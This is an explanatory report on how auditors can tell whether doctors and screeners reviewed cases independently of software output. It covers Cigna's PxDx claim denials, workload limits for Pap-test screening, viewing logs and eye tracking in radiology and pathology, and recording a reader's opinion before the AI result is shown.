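Cigna's records also decided part of the case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A Cigna medical officer declared that the company always sends a separate letter after a PxDx denial, and that it had no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. The court found that Cigna had not used PxDx on those three plaintiffs' claims, so they could not pursue their objections to it. Patients normally cannot see how an insurer processed their claims, so they can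 find it hard to rebut the insurer's records.

The lawsuit is still undecided. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial was then scheduled for 30 November 2027. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported that the California plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

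### What an average over a batch can show

Suppose a doctor spends ten minutes on a screen that lists 500 proposed denials and then submits them all. That averages 1.2 seconds per claim, but the average doesn't show how long she spent on any particular claim. She might have read ten claims for 55 seconds each and spent the last 50 seconds submitting the whole list, or she might have stepped away from the screen and read none.

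The average still limits how many claims she could have examined. If a proper examination takes at least *t* seconds, and she examined *n* of *N* claims one after another, she needed at least *n* × *t* seconds. The total time she had was *N* × the average, so:

share of claims examined ≤ average time per claim ÷ *t*

For the reported Cigna figures, the total is 300,000 × 1.2 seconds, or 100 hours of doctors' time. If an examination takes at least 30 seconds, the doctors could have examined at most 12,000 claims, or 4%. If five seconds are enough, the maximum is 24%. Even if the true average was ten times the reported one, they could have spent 30 seconds on at most 40% of the claims.

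This calculation works only if the total includes all the time doctors spent on the claims. Leaving out any time they spent studying the same claims earlier on another screen would make the ceiling too low. The total should not include time spent writing coverage policies.

The monthly count provides a second check that does not depend on the disputed average. A doctor who works 22 eight-hour days has 176 hours in a month. If she refused 60,000 claims in that time and did nothing else, she had about ten and a half seconds for each. That might be enough time to compare a pair of codes with a familiar policy, but not to read a patient's medical record.

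A patient can use the average to show that anyone was unlikely to have read his file, and a court may then reasonably expect the insurer to produce the log for his claim. The average alone cannot prove that nobody read the file, because neither calculation can identify which claims she examined.

### Workload limits in cervical screening

For more than twenty years, laboratories in the United States have worked under rules for machine-assisted review of Pap tests, in which a cytology screener examines cells from the cervix under a microscope. The rules limit how many slides a screener may examine in a day but set no minimum time for each slide.

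The FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003 and the FocalPoint system in 2008. Both scan a slide and select the fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells, 22 per slide for ThinPrep and 10 for FocalPoint. Elsheikh (2015), a pathologist at the Cleveland Clinic, explains that the screener looks at every selected field and may report the slide as negative if she finds nothing abnormal. If she finds an abnormality in any field, she must examine the whole slide (full manual review). By his estimates, American laboratories were using these systems for roughly 30 million Pap tests a year.

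The device's output limits what the screener sees, even though it does not tell her whether the slide is normal. When she reports a slide from the selected fields alone, she has not examined the rest of the material. If the abnormal cells lie outside those fields, she will not find them, however carefully she reads. The procedure allows her to rely on the machine's selection in this way, so following it cannot make her review independent of the machine.

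The cytology *Standard* in the Code of Federal Regulations sets a maximum of 100 slides per person in 24 hours, over a workday of at least eight hours. Someone who examines slides for four hours may therefore examine at most 50. Laboratories must record how many slides each person examined and for how many hours, including work at other laboratories. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each screener, which may be lower than 100, and reassesses it at least every six months. That limit depends partly on a second review of 10% of the cases the screener called negative.

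Counting slides became complicated once a screener could report a slide without examining all of it. According to Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, the original instructions allowed up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint. Government inspectors later found that laboratories were calculating workloads incorrectly. In 2010, the FDA and the federal agency that oversees laboratories settled on the following weights:

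- a slide examined only in the selected fields counts as 0.5;
- a slide that goes straight to full manual review counts as 1;
- a slide examined in the selected fields and then in full counts as 1.5.

A screener's workload for the day may not exceed 100. If she looks only at the selected fields on 80 slides and goes on to review another 20 in full, her workload is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 40 + 30 = 70, although she has handled 100 slides.

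If she never needed a full review, she could examine 200 slides. Over eight hours, that leaves 144 seconds per slide, or about 6.5 seconds for each of ThinPrep's 22 fields. In practice she would have less, because those eight hours also include breaks, checking patients' histories and entering results.

An awkward side effect of the weights is that a screener who does fewer full reviews is allowed to handle more slides. If *f* is the share of slides she examines in full after viewing the fields, each slide counts on average as 0.5 + *f*, so her maximum number of slides is the limit divided by 0.5 + *f*.

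| Share of slides with full review | Slides allowed at the federal limit of 100 | Slides allowed at a limit of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 140 |
| 3% | 188 | 132 |
| 15% | 153 | 107 |
| 20% | 142 | 100 |

Elsheikh reports that some published studies found full-review rates as low as 3%. A screener with that rate could handle 46 more slides a day than one with a rate of 20%, and both would be within the federal limit. The first screener's low rate might reflect an unusually healthy group of patients. She might also be passing over doubtful cells, because each one she noticed would require her to examine the whole slide.

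### What happened when screeners worked faster

Two studies tested the effect of speed directly, Elsheikh's with ThinPrep and Levi's with FocalPoint. Each followed three screeners who differed in experience and speed. The researchers asked the screeners to increase their daily output over three phases of six to eight weeks but told them there was no minimum.

When screeners examined more than 100 slides a day, they spent less time on each field, did fewer full reviews and reported fewer abnormalities. They also missed a larger share of the abnormal cases. All these changes were statistically significant.

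In Elsheikh's study, the screeners also used the borderline category "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance" less often. The slides they put in this category were more likely to come from women who tested positive for human papillomavirus, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Elsheikh concludes that the screeners had started to require stronger signs of abnormality before reporting it.

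Six screeners is a small sample, and Levi's study appeared only as an abstract. Output rose with each phase, so other changes over time may account for some of the apparent effect of speed. But the results fit Renshaw and Elsheikh's review of studies comparing ThinPrep with manual screening. Below 60 slides a day, workload did not affect accuracy. Between 60 and 103, the device helped screeners find more high-grade lesions, the changes most likely to become cancer. Above 103, that benefit disappeared. These figures count every slide as one, and they are well below the 200 fields-only slides that the federal formula allows.

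Earlier studies of laboratory records found that most of the abnormal cases that screeners missed had abnormal cells in at least one of the fields the device had selected. This suggests that the screeners were shown abnormal cells but failed to recognize them. A log of displayed fields would have looked complete in those cases.

Elsheikh also criticizes the trials behind the original limits for leaving out the time screeners spent at the computer and for calculating daily output from hourly rates without allowing for breaks or fatigue. No screener in the trials worked at the highest daily rates.

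### The 2011 recommendations and New York's proposal

In 2011, the American Society of Cytopathology recommended stricter limits for machine-assisted screening. A screener should spend no more than seven hours a day examining Pap tests, and a laboratory's average workload should not exceed 70 slides per screener per day under the federal weights. Screeners should also examine in full at least 15% of the slides the device has processed, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher. A laboratory that finds abnormalities in 10% of its slides would therefore need to examine 20% in full.

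The minimum full-review rate addresses a weakness of the workload limit, since screeners can no longer make room for more slides by avoiding full reviews. A screener short of full reviews near the end of the month could still meet the minimum by choosing a few easy slides and going over them quickly. Most of the major professional societies in the field endorsed the recommendations, which did not replace the federal maximum of 100.

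New York's workload limit is stricter than the federal one, but the state may relax it. A screener may currently examine at most 80 gynaecological slides a day, though a laboratory director can raise this to 96 for someone with a good record. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), a set of revisions proposed in August, would raise the limit to 100 for everyone and delete the procedure for individual exceptions. Screeners would have to spread the 100 slides over at least eight hours of actual examination, not an eight-hour workday.

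In New York, a screener who examines slides for seven hours, the longest day the Society recommends, may currently examine 70 gynaecological slides. The proposal would raise that limit to 87. Laboratories would still have to assess screeners every three months during their first year with a machine-assisted system, and every six months after that.

Inspectors can enforce limits like these using simple records, but the records contain only daily totals. A screener could spend most of the morning on ten difficult slides, rush through the other sixty and still meet every limit. The rules prohibit an impossible pace, but complying with them does not show that she examined any particular slide properly.

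### Why short times prove more than long ones

A very short reading time can show that a reviewer did not examine a case. If four images take three seconds to appear and the radiologist signs one second after opening the case, she did not examine them in that session. An auditor has to rule out that she viewed them in an earlier session or on another workstation, or read the case first and signed the report later, before concluding that she never examined them. If he rules these out, he can also conclude that she did not review the case independently.

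Choosing the minimum reading time is the harder task. An experienced radiologist may need only a few seconds to recognize a normal X-ray, so the threshold has to be very low to avoid flagging her honest work. A threshold that low will catch a reviewer who opens nothing, but it will miss one who glances at each image and moves on. Announcing the threshold makes it less useful, because a reviewer who knows that the hospital flags every reading under 30 seconds can leave each case open for 31 seconds.

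A long reading time proves much less. The reviewer may have been on the phone, or reading the software's draft instead of the patient's file. Even time spent on the images is weak evidence of whether the machine influenced her, since average reading time can stay the same when radiologists start using AI. A radiologist who finds a doubtful spot and dismisses it because of a "normal" tag may take just as long as one who would have signed the same report without the tag.

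## Eye tracking and image-viewing records

A radiologist can keep a mammogram open for thirty seconds and look at only one corner of it. An ordinary access log will not show this, but two more detailed kinds of record might. Some image viewers log which part of an image was on the screen, at what magnification and for how long. Eye-tracking cameras estimate where on the screen the reader was looking. Researchers have used both to study how doctors read images, with and without AI.

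### Viewing logs in digital pathology

Viewing logs are most informative in pathology. A digitized tissue slide is too large to show in full detail on one screen, so the pathologist has to pan across it and zoom in to see individual cells. The software logs the position and magnification of the visible area (the viewport) over time, so an auditor can replay the session. A chest X-ray fits on one screen, so the same kind of log may contain little more than when the image was opened and closed.

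*Characterizing Diagnostic Search Patterns in Digital Breast Pathology* (Mercan, Shapiro and colleagues, 2017) analysed the logs of 87 pathologists who read breast biopsies without AI. The researchers divided 240 slides into four sets of 60, and each pathologist read one set in random order on their own computer. Nobody told the pathologists that they had already read the same cases in an earlier round. Three experts had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each slide.

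The viewer produced about 1.03 million entries for 5,220 readings, or roughly 200 per reading. The researchers discarded 907 entries that lasted more than a minute because they assumed the pathologist was no longer reading.

The logs showed two styles of search. "Scanners" keep the same magnification and pan across the slide, while "drillers" zoom in on one spot, zoom out and choose another. Scanners took longer but were no more accurate. On average, panning made up 75% of the log entries in readings that understated the disease, 74% in readings that matched the experts' diagnosis and 73% in readings that overstated it. Women scanned more than men (82% against 70%). An audit rule that treated drilling as careless would therefore penalize men more often for a habit with no measurable effect on their accuracy.

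The pathologists also read faster as they worked through the 60 cases, and their agreement with the experts did not change significantly. A falling reading time is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, at least among people still getting used to the software.

The average zoom level was 7.9 in readings that understated the disease, 8.9 in those that matched and 9.9 in those that overstated it. But zooming in may not have caused the overstatement, because a pathologist who already suspects cancer has a reason to look closer. The pattern also differs between tissues. In *Automated analysis of whole slide digital skin biopsy images*, Ghezloo and colleagues found that skin biopsy readings by 32 pathologists were more likely to be correct when the average zoom was higher.

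Accurate readers of the skin slides also tended to spend a larger share of their time on the area that an expert panel had marked as most important. An auditor of routine work would find this measure hard to use, because no panel has marked the slide. The auditor might know which area mattered only after a cancer was discovered and someone located it on the old image.

A viewing log is strongest as evidence of what a pathologist did not examine. If the area with the cancer never appeared at a magnification that makes cells visible, she cannot have examined the cells there. The auditor has to choose that minimum magnification. The viewer that Mercan and colleagues used opened every slide at its lowest zoom level, so without a minimum, much of each slide would count as viewed as soon as it opened.

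### From gaze points to fixations and coverage

A viewing log cannot show which part of the viewport the reader looked at, so researchers use eye tracking for that. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a small device in front of the screen with two infrared lights and a camera. The camera captures the lights' reflections from the radiologist's eyes, and software uses them to calculate where on the screen she is looking. The equipment needs calibrating, usually by having her look at a series of points at known positions.

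The result is a list of screen positions and times, often 60 or more per second. Eyes do not glide smoothly over an image. They rest on one spot for a fraction of a second and then jump to another, and the software groups neighbouring points into a fixation when the eyes rest. Researchers then calculate measures such as:

- dwell time, the total time that the gaze spent in a chosen region, such as a tumour and a small margin around it;
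- time to first fixation, the delay before the gaze first reached that region;
- coverage, the share of the breast or lung that came close enough to the gaze to count as viewed.

Measured coverage depends heavily on how close to the reader's gaze an area must be to count as viewed. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) counted everything within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, which is about 2.6 cm on a screen 60 cm away. Radiologists in that mammography study covered about 10% of the breast. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) laid a grid over the lungs in chest X-rays and counted every square that the gaze path crossed, with a margin of about 1.1 degrees. Its radiologists typically covered between 47% and 86% of the lungs. A hospital that requires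 readers to cover "at least half the image" would therefore also need to specify how coverage is calculated.

For images that the reader can zoom, an auditor needs both the eye-tracking record and the image-viewing record. Suppose the left edge of the viewport is at column 12,000 of a slide displayed at half its full resolution. A pathologist who looks 400 pixels to the right of that edge is looking at column 12,000 + 400 × 2 = 12,800. After the pathologist pans or zooms, the same point on the screen may show different tissue. *PathoGaze1.0* (2025) describes a test viewer that records the viewport, mouse and keyboard together with the pathologist's gaze and diagnosis.

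### How AI changes what radiologists look at

Gommers and colleagues asked 12 breast screening radiologists to read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. The software gave each examination a risk category, and the radiologists could switch on marks showing suspicious areas.

The radiologists distinguished women with cancer from those without it more accurately when they had AI. The area under the curve, on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Their fixations covered less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%), but they looked at the tumours for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Mean reading time was 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without, a difference that could easily be chance, so an auditor who had only reading times would probably not have noticed that the radiologists searched the images differently.

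Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. That is true as long as the software is usually right about where the tumours are, because the radiologist then loses little by looking less at the rest of the breast. If the software misses a tumour, looking less there could lead her to miss it too. The test set also differed from ordinary screening. In an editorial that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes, Jeremy Wolfe called for a study in a real screening population, where perhaps 0.4% of women have cancer, because the frequency of disease affects how people search.

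In a study by Matsumoto and colleagues, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes drawn around suspicious spots, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. They believed the boxes were AI output. The gaze analysis covered the 96 images in which a box correctly marked a nodule or mass. With the boxes, the radiologists found the spot 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The session with boxes always came first, so some of the extra time and coverage may reflect unfamiliarity with the images.

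In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues looked at what happens when the AI is wrong. Their full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The software failed to mark the cancer in 14 cases and marked something suspicious in 14 women without cancer.

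On the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their fixation rate changed much less, from 0.47 per second without AI to 0.44 with it.

The readers did better with AI even on healthy women's mammograms that it had falsely marked. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, while their average fixation shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when they read it alone. Only two did so with the software, which had marked three areas but given them low scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers, which could explain the higher specificity.

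A slightly less thorough search therefore accompanied much worse decisions on the missed cancers and better decisions on the false alarms. (Trade reports garble the fixation lengths. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, gives them as 54 and 56 seconds, which is longer than most of the readings, and AuntMinnie attributes them to the missed cancers.)

Hall also quotes Taib and colleagues as finding that fixation behaviour changed only when the AI was wrong. The AI is right in most real cases, so these measures might not show whether the reader relied on it. The study was small, used one company's software and involved readers with little experience of AI, so the exact figures may not apply to a programme where people use such software every day.

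### Why gaze cannot classify a single reading

All these results are averages over many readings. To judge whether a single reading was independent, an auditor would need a gaze measure whose values rarely overlap between independent and dependent readings. None of the three AI studies provides one. The problem is clearest in the chest X-ray study, which reports results for each radiologist. The coverage figures below come from the images with correct boxes, and the last two rows come from 12 other images in which the display left a nodule or mass unmarked.

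| Measure | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lung coverage, session without boxes | 68% | 47% | 62% |
| Median lung coverage, session with boxes | 86% | 53% | 74% |
| Correct on the 12 unmarked cases, session without boxes | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Correct on the 12 unmarked cases, session with boxes | 8 | 2 | 7 |

Radiologist 2 followed the display most closely, agreeing with it in about 95% of all cases. This radiologist read 8 of the 12 unmarked cases correctly without boxes but only 2 with them. Yet median coverage and reading time both rose slightly with the boxes, so the boxes did not make this radiologist's search look careless.

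Lung coverage with and without boxes overlaps heavily, even for one radiologist. The middle half of Radiologist 2's readings covered 37% to 57% of the lungs without boxes and 43% to 63% with them, so a reading with 50% coverage could belong to either session. Comparing radiologists is no easier, because Radiologist 1 covered more of the lungs without boxes than Radiologist 2 did with them. Radiologist 2 also had the lowest coverage of the three when there was no output to follow, so low coverage alone doesn't show that a reader followed the output.

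Even with a better gaze measure, the main difficulty would remain that software can change how a reviewer searches without changing her conclusion, and vice versa. A radiologist may look first at the spot the software marked and still reach the conclusion she would have reached alone. She may also search thoroughly and still defer to the software.

### Looking without recognizing

People can look directly at an abnormality and still not report it. In *Detection or decision errors?*, an older experiment on why observers miss early lung cancer on chest X-rays, Manning, Ethell and Donovan measured how conspicuous each nodule was and recorded the observers' eye movements. Conspicuity was a poor guide to how well observers performed, and the observers had fixated most of the nodules. Many of the misses were therefore probably failures to recognize a nodule or judge it correctly, which a record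 of where the observers looked would not have revealed.

In a lung CT study described by Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists almost always looked near the nodules they found, but looking near a nodule didn't prove that they had recognized it. They searched an average of 26.7% of the lung tissue in just over three minutes. In 990 of 992 correct detections, the nodule was within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked. Recognition of nodules within the searched area ranged from 47 of 100 for one radiologist to 103 of 124 for another.

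Eye tracking gives an auditor one fairly strong test. If a radiologist reports a nodule that the software marked, and a complete gaze record shows she never looked near it, she probably copied the finding. The test will rarely catch anyone, because a mark on the screen attracts attention and even a careless reader is likely to glance at it. It also helps little when the radiologist reports a normal image, since there is no particular spot she had to look at.

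Marks can create a further problem when a patient has more than one abnormality. According to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, noticing one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others. A radiologist might examine a marked tumour carefully and look at a second, unmarked one without noticing it. Her gaze record would show that she had looked at both.

### Recording gaze in routine work

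Viewing logs are easy to collect once the software supports them. Walkowski, Lundin and colleagues (2014), in *Students' performance during practical examination on whole slide images*, tracked 88 students during a pathology exam without special equipment, and their system gathered the data centrally from many users at once. In *PathStream* (2026), five pathologists reviewed 1,791 slides in a viewer that saved the viewport ten times a second. At that rate, a minute on one slide produces 600 entries, which is a small amount of data. However, the researchers customized their viewer to do this, and a hospital would depend on its supplier to add the same function.

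Eye tracking requires much more of a hospital. *Take a break*, a study of fatigue in NHS breast screening, shows that eye tracking can be done at readers' normal workstations. The researchers mounted three eye-tracking cameras on the clinical monitor, used another monitor for calibration and checking, and dimmed the lights during the experiment. A supervising experimenter recorded the readers' findings. A hospital that wanted gaze records for every case would have to equip each workstation, keep the cameras calibrated and pay someone to deal with faulty recordings.

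Some recordings will fail even under experimental conditions. Matsumoto and colleagues accepted a reading if the camera captured the reader's gaze more than half the time, and they needed acceptable recordings from both sessions. Of the 288 planned pairs of readings, 41 did not qualify. Radiologists look away from the screen for ordinary reasons, such as checking where their hands are. An auditor could not treat a gap in the recording as proof of inattention, but if he ignored every gap, he could not detect a reader who looked away.

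Gaze recordings also contain information about the reader that is unrelated to any particular patient. *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)* used eye tracking to study fatigue in 26 NHS readers. *Zoom behavior during visual search modulates pupil diameter* examined pathologists' pupil size as a sign of their mental state. An employer that collected gaze data to check for independent review could also use it to judge who tires early or finds the work difficult.

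The fatigue researchers had ethics committee approval and written consent from every participant. Staff would find it harder to refuse if their hospital recorded gaze on every case. They might also worry about lawsuits, because a recording showing a radiologist looking at a tumour for two seconds before signing "normal" could sway a jury, even though experiments show that careful readers do this too.

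A hospital could avoid many of these problems by recording gaze only in occasional sessions with volunteers. It would learn how its readers tend to respond to the software, though they may read more carefully than usual when they know a camera is tracking their eyes. It would also have no gaze record of a case a patient later disputes.

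## Recording an opinion before the machine output is shown

Access logs and gaze recordings show what a reviewer did, but not what she would have concluded without the machine output. The simplest way to find out is to record her opinion before she sees the output. Software can enforce this by withholding the output until she has entered an opinion.

### The procedure

For a screening mammogram, the steps are:

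1. The radiologist opens the case. The software has already analysed the images, but neither the viewer nor the worklist displays any mark, score or tag.
2. She examines the images and enters an opinion, either "normal" or "recall" (ask the woman to return for more tests), with the location of anything suspicious.
3. The software stores this opinion with her name and the time, and locks it.
4. The output appears, and the software logs when.
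5. She looks at the images again if she wants to and enters a final opinion.
6. If she has changed her mind, she gives the reason.

Without a lock on her first opinion, a reviewer could look at the output and then edit that opinion to match it. If she has made a slip, such as typing "left" for "right", the software should add the correction as a new entry and keep the old one.

Recording the location of a finding matters because two opinions can share a label and still differ. Suppose a reviewer first enters "recall" because of a spot in the left breast, and the software then marks only the right breast. If her final opinion is "recall" because of the right breast, a log without locations would show no change.

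### What the entries establish

An opinion recorded before the machine output is shown is the only record from ordinary work of what the reviewer herself thought of the case without it. Signatures, access logs and viewing records all come from a session in which the output may already have influenced her. A colleague can re-read the case later without the output, but that produces the colleague's opinion.

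The procedure still leaves one thing unknown, which is what she would have concluded if the output had been different.

| First opinion | Machine output | Final opinion | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | normal | The output did not change her conclusion, but a "suspicious" output might have |
| normal | suspicious | normal | She kept her conclusion despite the output |
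| normal | suspicious | recall | She changed her mind after seeing the output, probably because of it |
| recall | normal | normal | She dropped her own finding after seeing the output, probably because of it |

The word "probably" is needed because a second look can change a radiologist's mind even without software. Her stated reason is useful evidence, but it is self-reported.

Most screening cases fall in the top row, where ordinary records are least informative. If the reviewer recorded a genuine first opinion, an auditor knows that the reviewer reached "normal" on her own.

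A hospital also has to decide whether the reviewer's initial opinion or final decision must be independent. A radiologist who rightly changes "normal" to "recall" because of a software mark has not made an independent final decision, but she has met a rule that requires only that she form her own view before consulting the software.

### Sequential and cross-over designs

Researchers who test detection software must also decide when to show readers its output. In the design that the FDA's guidance on reader studies calls sequential, each reader interprets a case without the software and then immediately interprets it again with the software's marks. Because the two readings are so close together, day-to-day variation in the reader's judgment has little effect on the comparison. But the reader also gets extra time with each case, which may account for some of the improvement.

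In concurrent reading, readers see the output before they finish reading the case, so the guidance suggests a cross-over design. Researchers randomly divide the cases into two groups, A and B. In the first session, readers read group A without the software and group B with it. After a break called a washout period, they read group A with the software and group B without it.

The swap cancels out the effect of practice. Suppose the software raises the share of correct readings by 4 percentage points, and having seen the images before raises it by 2. In group A, where the aided reading comes second, readers do 6 points better with the software. In group B, where it comes first, they do only 2 points better. The average is 4, the software's real effect. If the aided session always came second, as in the Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the researchers would measure 6. The disadvantage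 of the cross-over design is that two separate sessions add random variation.

The washout must be long enough for readers to forget the output as well as the images. A reader who saw the marks on a group B case in the first session might remember them when she later reads that case without the output. The FDA notes that a gap longer than its four-week minimum may be advisable.

A screening programme could not read every mammogram twice a month apart, so in routine work only the sequential order is practical.

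Drug trials also depend on independent opinions. Many send their scans to a central reading centre, where specialists grade them without knowing which treatment each patient received. According to *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, such centres rely heavily on several independent readers because they need highly reproducible results. The study proposes that software replace one reader, with arbitration. A centre could show afterwards that the human reader worked independently only if it had stored her grade before she or the arbitrator saw the software's.

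### What radiologists saw in four screening studies

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations in the highest category, and one read the rest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the viewer initially hid the software's marks on suspicious areas, and that readers were instructed to turn them on at the end of the case.

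Readers could see the risk score from the start, in the worklist and on the image monitor, so their first read was not unaided. The software provided marks only for scores of 8 and above, or about 30% of examinations. For the rest, the score was the entire output, so readers saw all of it before recording an opinion. The researchers also told readers to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, which made following the software the default for those women.

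*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the same trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, adds that the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. Neither paper mentions readers entering an opinion before they turned on the marks. The trial's readings without AI came from the control group, so they concern different women.

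The German PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues preserved the radiologists' opinions from before the "safety net" alert and their decisions after it for the 2,233 examinations, out of 260,739 in the AI group, in which the alert appeared. The radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 of these examinations, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected it in the other 1,156. Their first opinions were not fully unaided, because they could already see that the AI had not tagged the examination "normal".

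*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that tested software as an independent reader. Diagnostic Imaging (2023) reports that the later consensus discussions took the AI findings into account. The word "independent" suggests that the radiologists first read without those findings, but the final decisions could still depend on the software.

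In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the AI results, while the software acted as a third reader. The radiologists could then see its results at the consensus meeting, where they also discussed every case the software had given a risk score of 10.

| Study | Output visible from the start | Output revealed later | Unaided opinion preserved |
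|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, AI group | Risk score | Marks, when the reader turned them on | No |
| PRAIM, AI viewer | "Normal" tag, or its absence | Alert, after an "unsuspicious" reading | Only in part, where the alert appeared |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Probably none | AI findings, at the consensus discussion | Probably |
| Third-reader study | None | AI results, at the consensus meeting | Yes |

### Residents who saw their own first ratings

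A second reading may not be independent of the first, even after a long gap. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents in Romania rated 223 breasts without AI and again, four weeks later, with it. They rated suspicion from 1 to 5 on the standard BI-RADS scale, and also rated their confidence.

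The four-week washout met the FDA's minimum, but it could not keep the residents' first ratings from influencing their second. In the second session, the researchers showed the residents their own first ratings along with the AI output and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Cîrlig and colleagues therefore call the result "anchored" reassessment and warn against treating it as an independent reading with AI.

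The residents changed their BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%), raising it in 125 and lowering it in 91. In the other 90%, they may often have left their earlier answer in place, so this doesn't show that they would have chosen the same category again on a fresh reading. The changes are also hard to attribute to the AI, because no group read the images a second time without it, and some residents might have changed their minds anyway.

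The first ratings are a sound record of unaided opinion because the residents had not yet seen the AI output. The same is true of a locked first read in a hospital. In both settings, the reviewer knows her first opinion when she enters the final one, so the procedure produces only one independent opinion per case.

It would be useful for a hospital log to include two things the study recorded, the reason for changing a rating and the reviewer's confidence. Residents who changed a rating had to choose whether the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, they trusted the AI over their own judgement, or they had some other reason. An auditor can check the image for the overlooked finding, while the second reason is close to an admission of deference. Residents changed their category, their confidence or both in 24.3% of readings, and in about 15% of readings they changed only their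 confidence, which a log of categories alone would have missed.

### How a first opinion can fail

A radiologist in a hurry can defeat the procedure by entering "normal" for every case, waiting for the output and then starting to read. Most of her first opinions will still be correct, because few women in a screening programme have cancer. An auditor could compare how long she spends on each case before and after the output appears. Two seconds before and thirty after would suggest that her first opinion was a placeholder. The auditor could also count how often her first opinion is "recall". In the German study, about 12% of examinations went to a consensus conference, which takes place if at least one radiologist finds something suspicious, so a radiologist whose first opinion is "normal" several hundred times in a row would need to explain why.

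Honest readers may also be less careful when they expect a correction. The FDA warns that a reader in a sequential study may "undercall" the unaided reading, reporting too little at first because she knows the software's marks are coming. A radiologist with a faint doubt might enter "normal" and rely on the software to flag the case. She has not seen the output, so its content cannot affect her opinion, but knowing that it is coming does. She might have looked harder in a clinic without the software.

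The FDA's suggested remedy is to withhold the software's output on a random fraction of cases and tell the reader which ones only after she has entered her first opinion. Her first opinion on those cases is final, so she has a reason to take every first reading seriously. The FDA also recommends randomizing separately for each reader, so that every case still gets an aided reading from someone. A hospital that did this with real patients would have to accept that some would not benefit from the software, unless another radiologist read their images with it.

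The worklist can reveal the machine output before the radiologist opens a case. In the German study, the AI viewer offered a list containing only examinations tagged as normal, which radiologists could read in quick succession. Some read everything on that list, then switched to their ordinary software for the remaining examinations. That software displayed no AI results, so a log would record the later readings as unaided, even though the radiologists knew that the AI had not tagged any of these examinations as normal.

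An earlier reader can also pass on the machine output. In MASAI, the second radiologist could see the assessment of a colleague who had read the case with the AI marks, so hiding the marks from her would not have been enough to make her reading independent. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which second readers received the first reader's marks on the images of 220 women. The first reader was sometimes a radiologist and sometimes an AI model. For half the cases the researchers did not say which, so a second reader could follow a machine output without knowing she had seen one.

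Some software lets the reader choose when to see the machine output. The MASAI radiologists turned on the marks themselves, and an instruction to wait until the end of the case does not prevent a reader from turning them on sooner. If a hospital's viewer works this way, its log needs to record when the marks first appeared on the screen. It is much easier to prove that the reader's opinion came first if the viewer cannot display the output until the system has stored that opinion. Even then, an auditor should check whether the same output was available elsewhere, such as in the image archive or a draft report.

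### What mock jurors made of a first reading

Reading a scan before seeing the AI output may also affect how people judge a radiologist who makes a mistake. In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein and colleagues tested this with 282 people who acted as jurors in an invented malpractice case. In the case, a patient with stroke symptoms had a brain scan. AI correctly flagged it as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient a drug that makes bleeding worse, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

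Half the participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI result. Of these, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient. The others read that he had interpreted it once before seeing the AI result and again afterwards, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient. The difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0002). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to what the researchers found for scenarios without any AI. (The article also states the main result the wrong way round in one sentence, but its figures are correct.)

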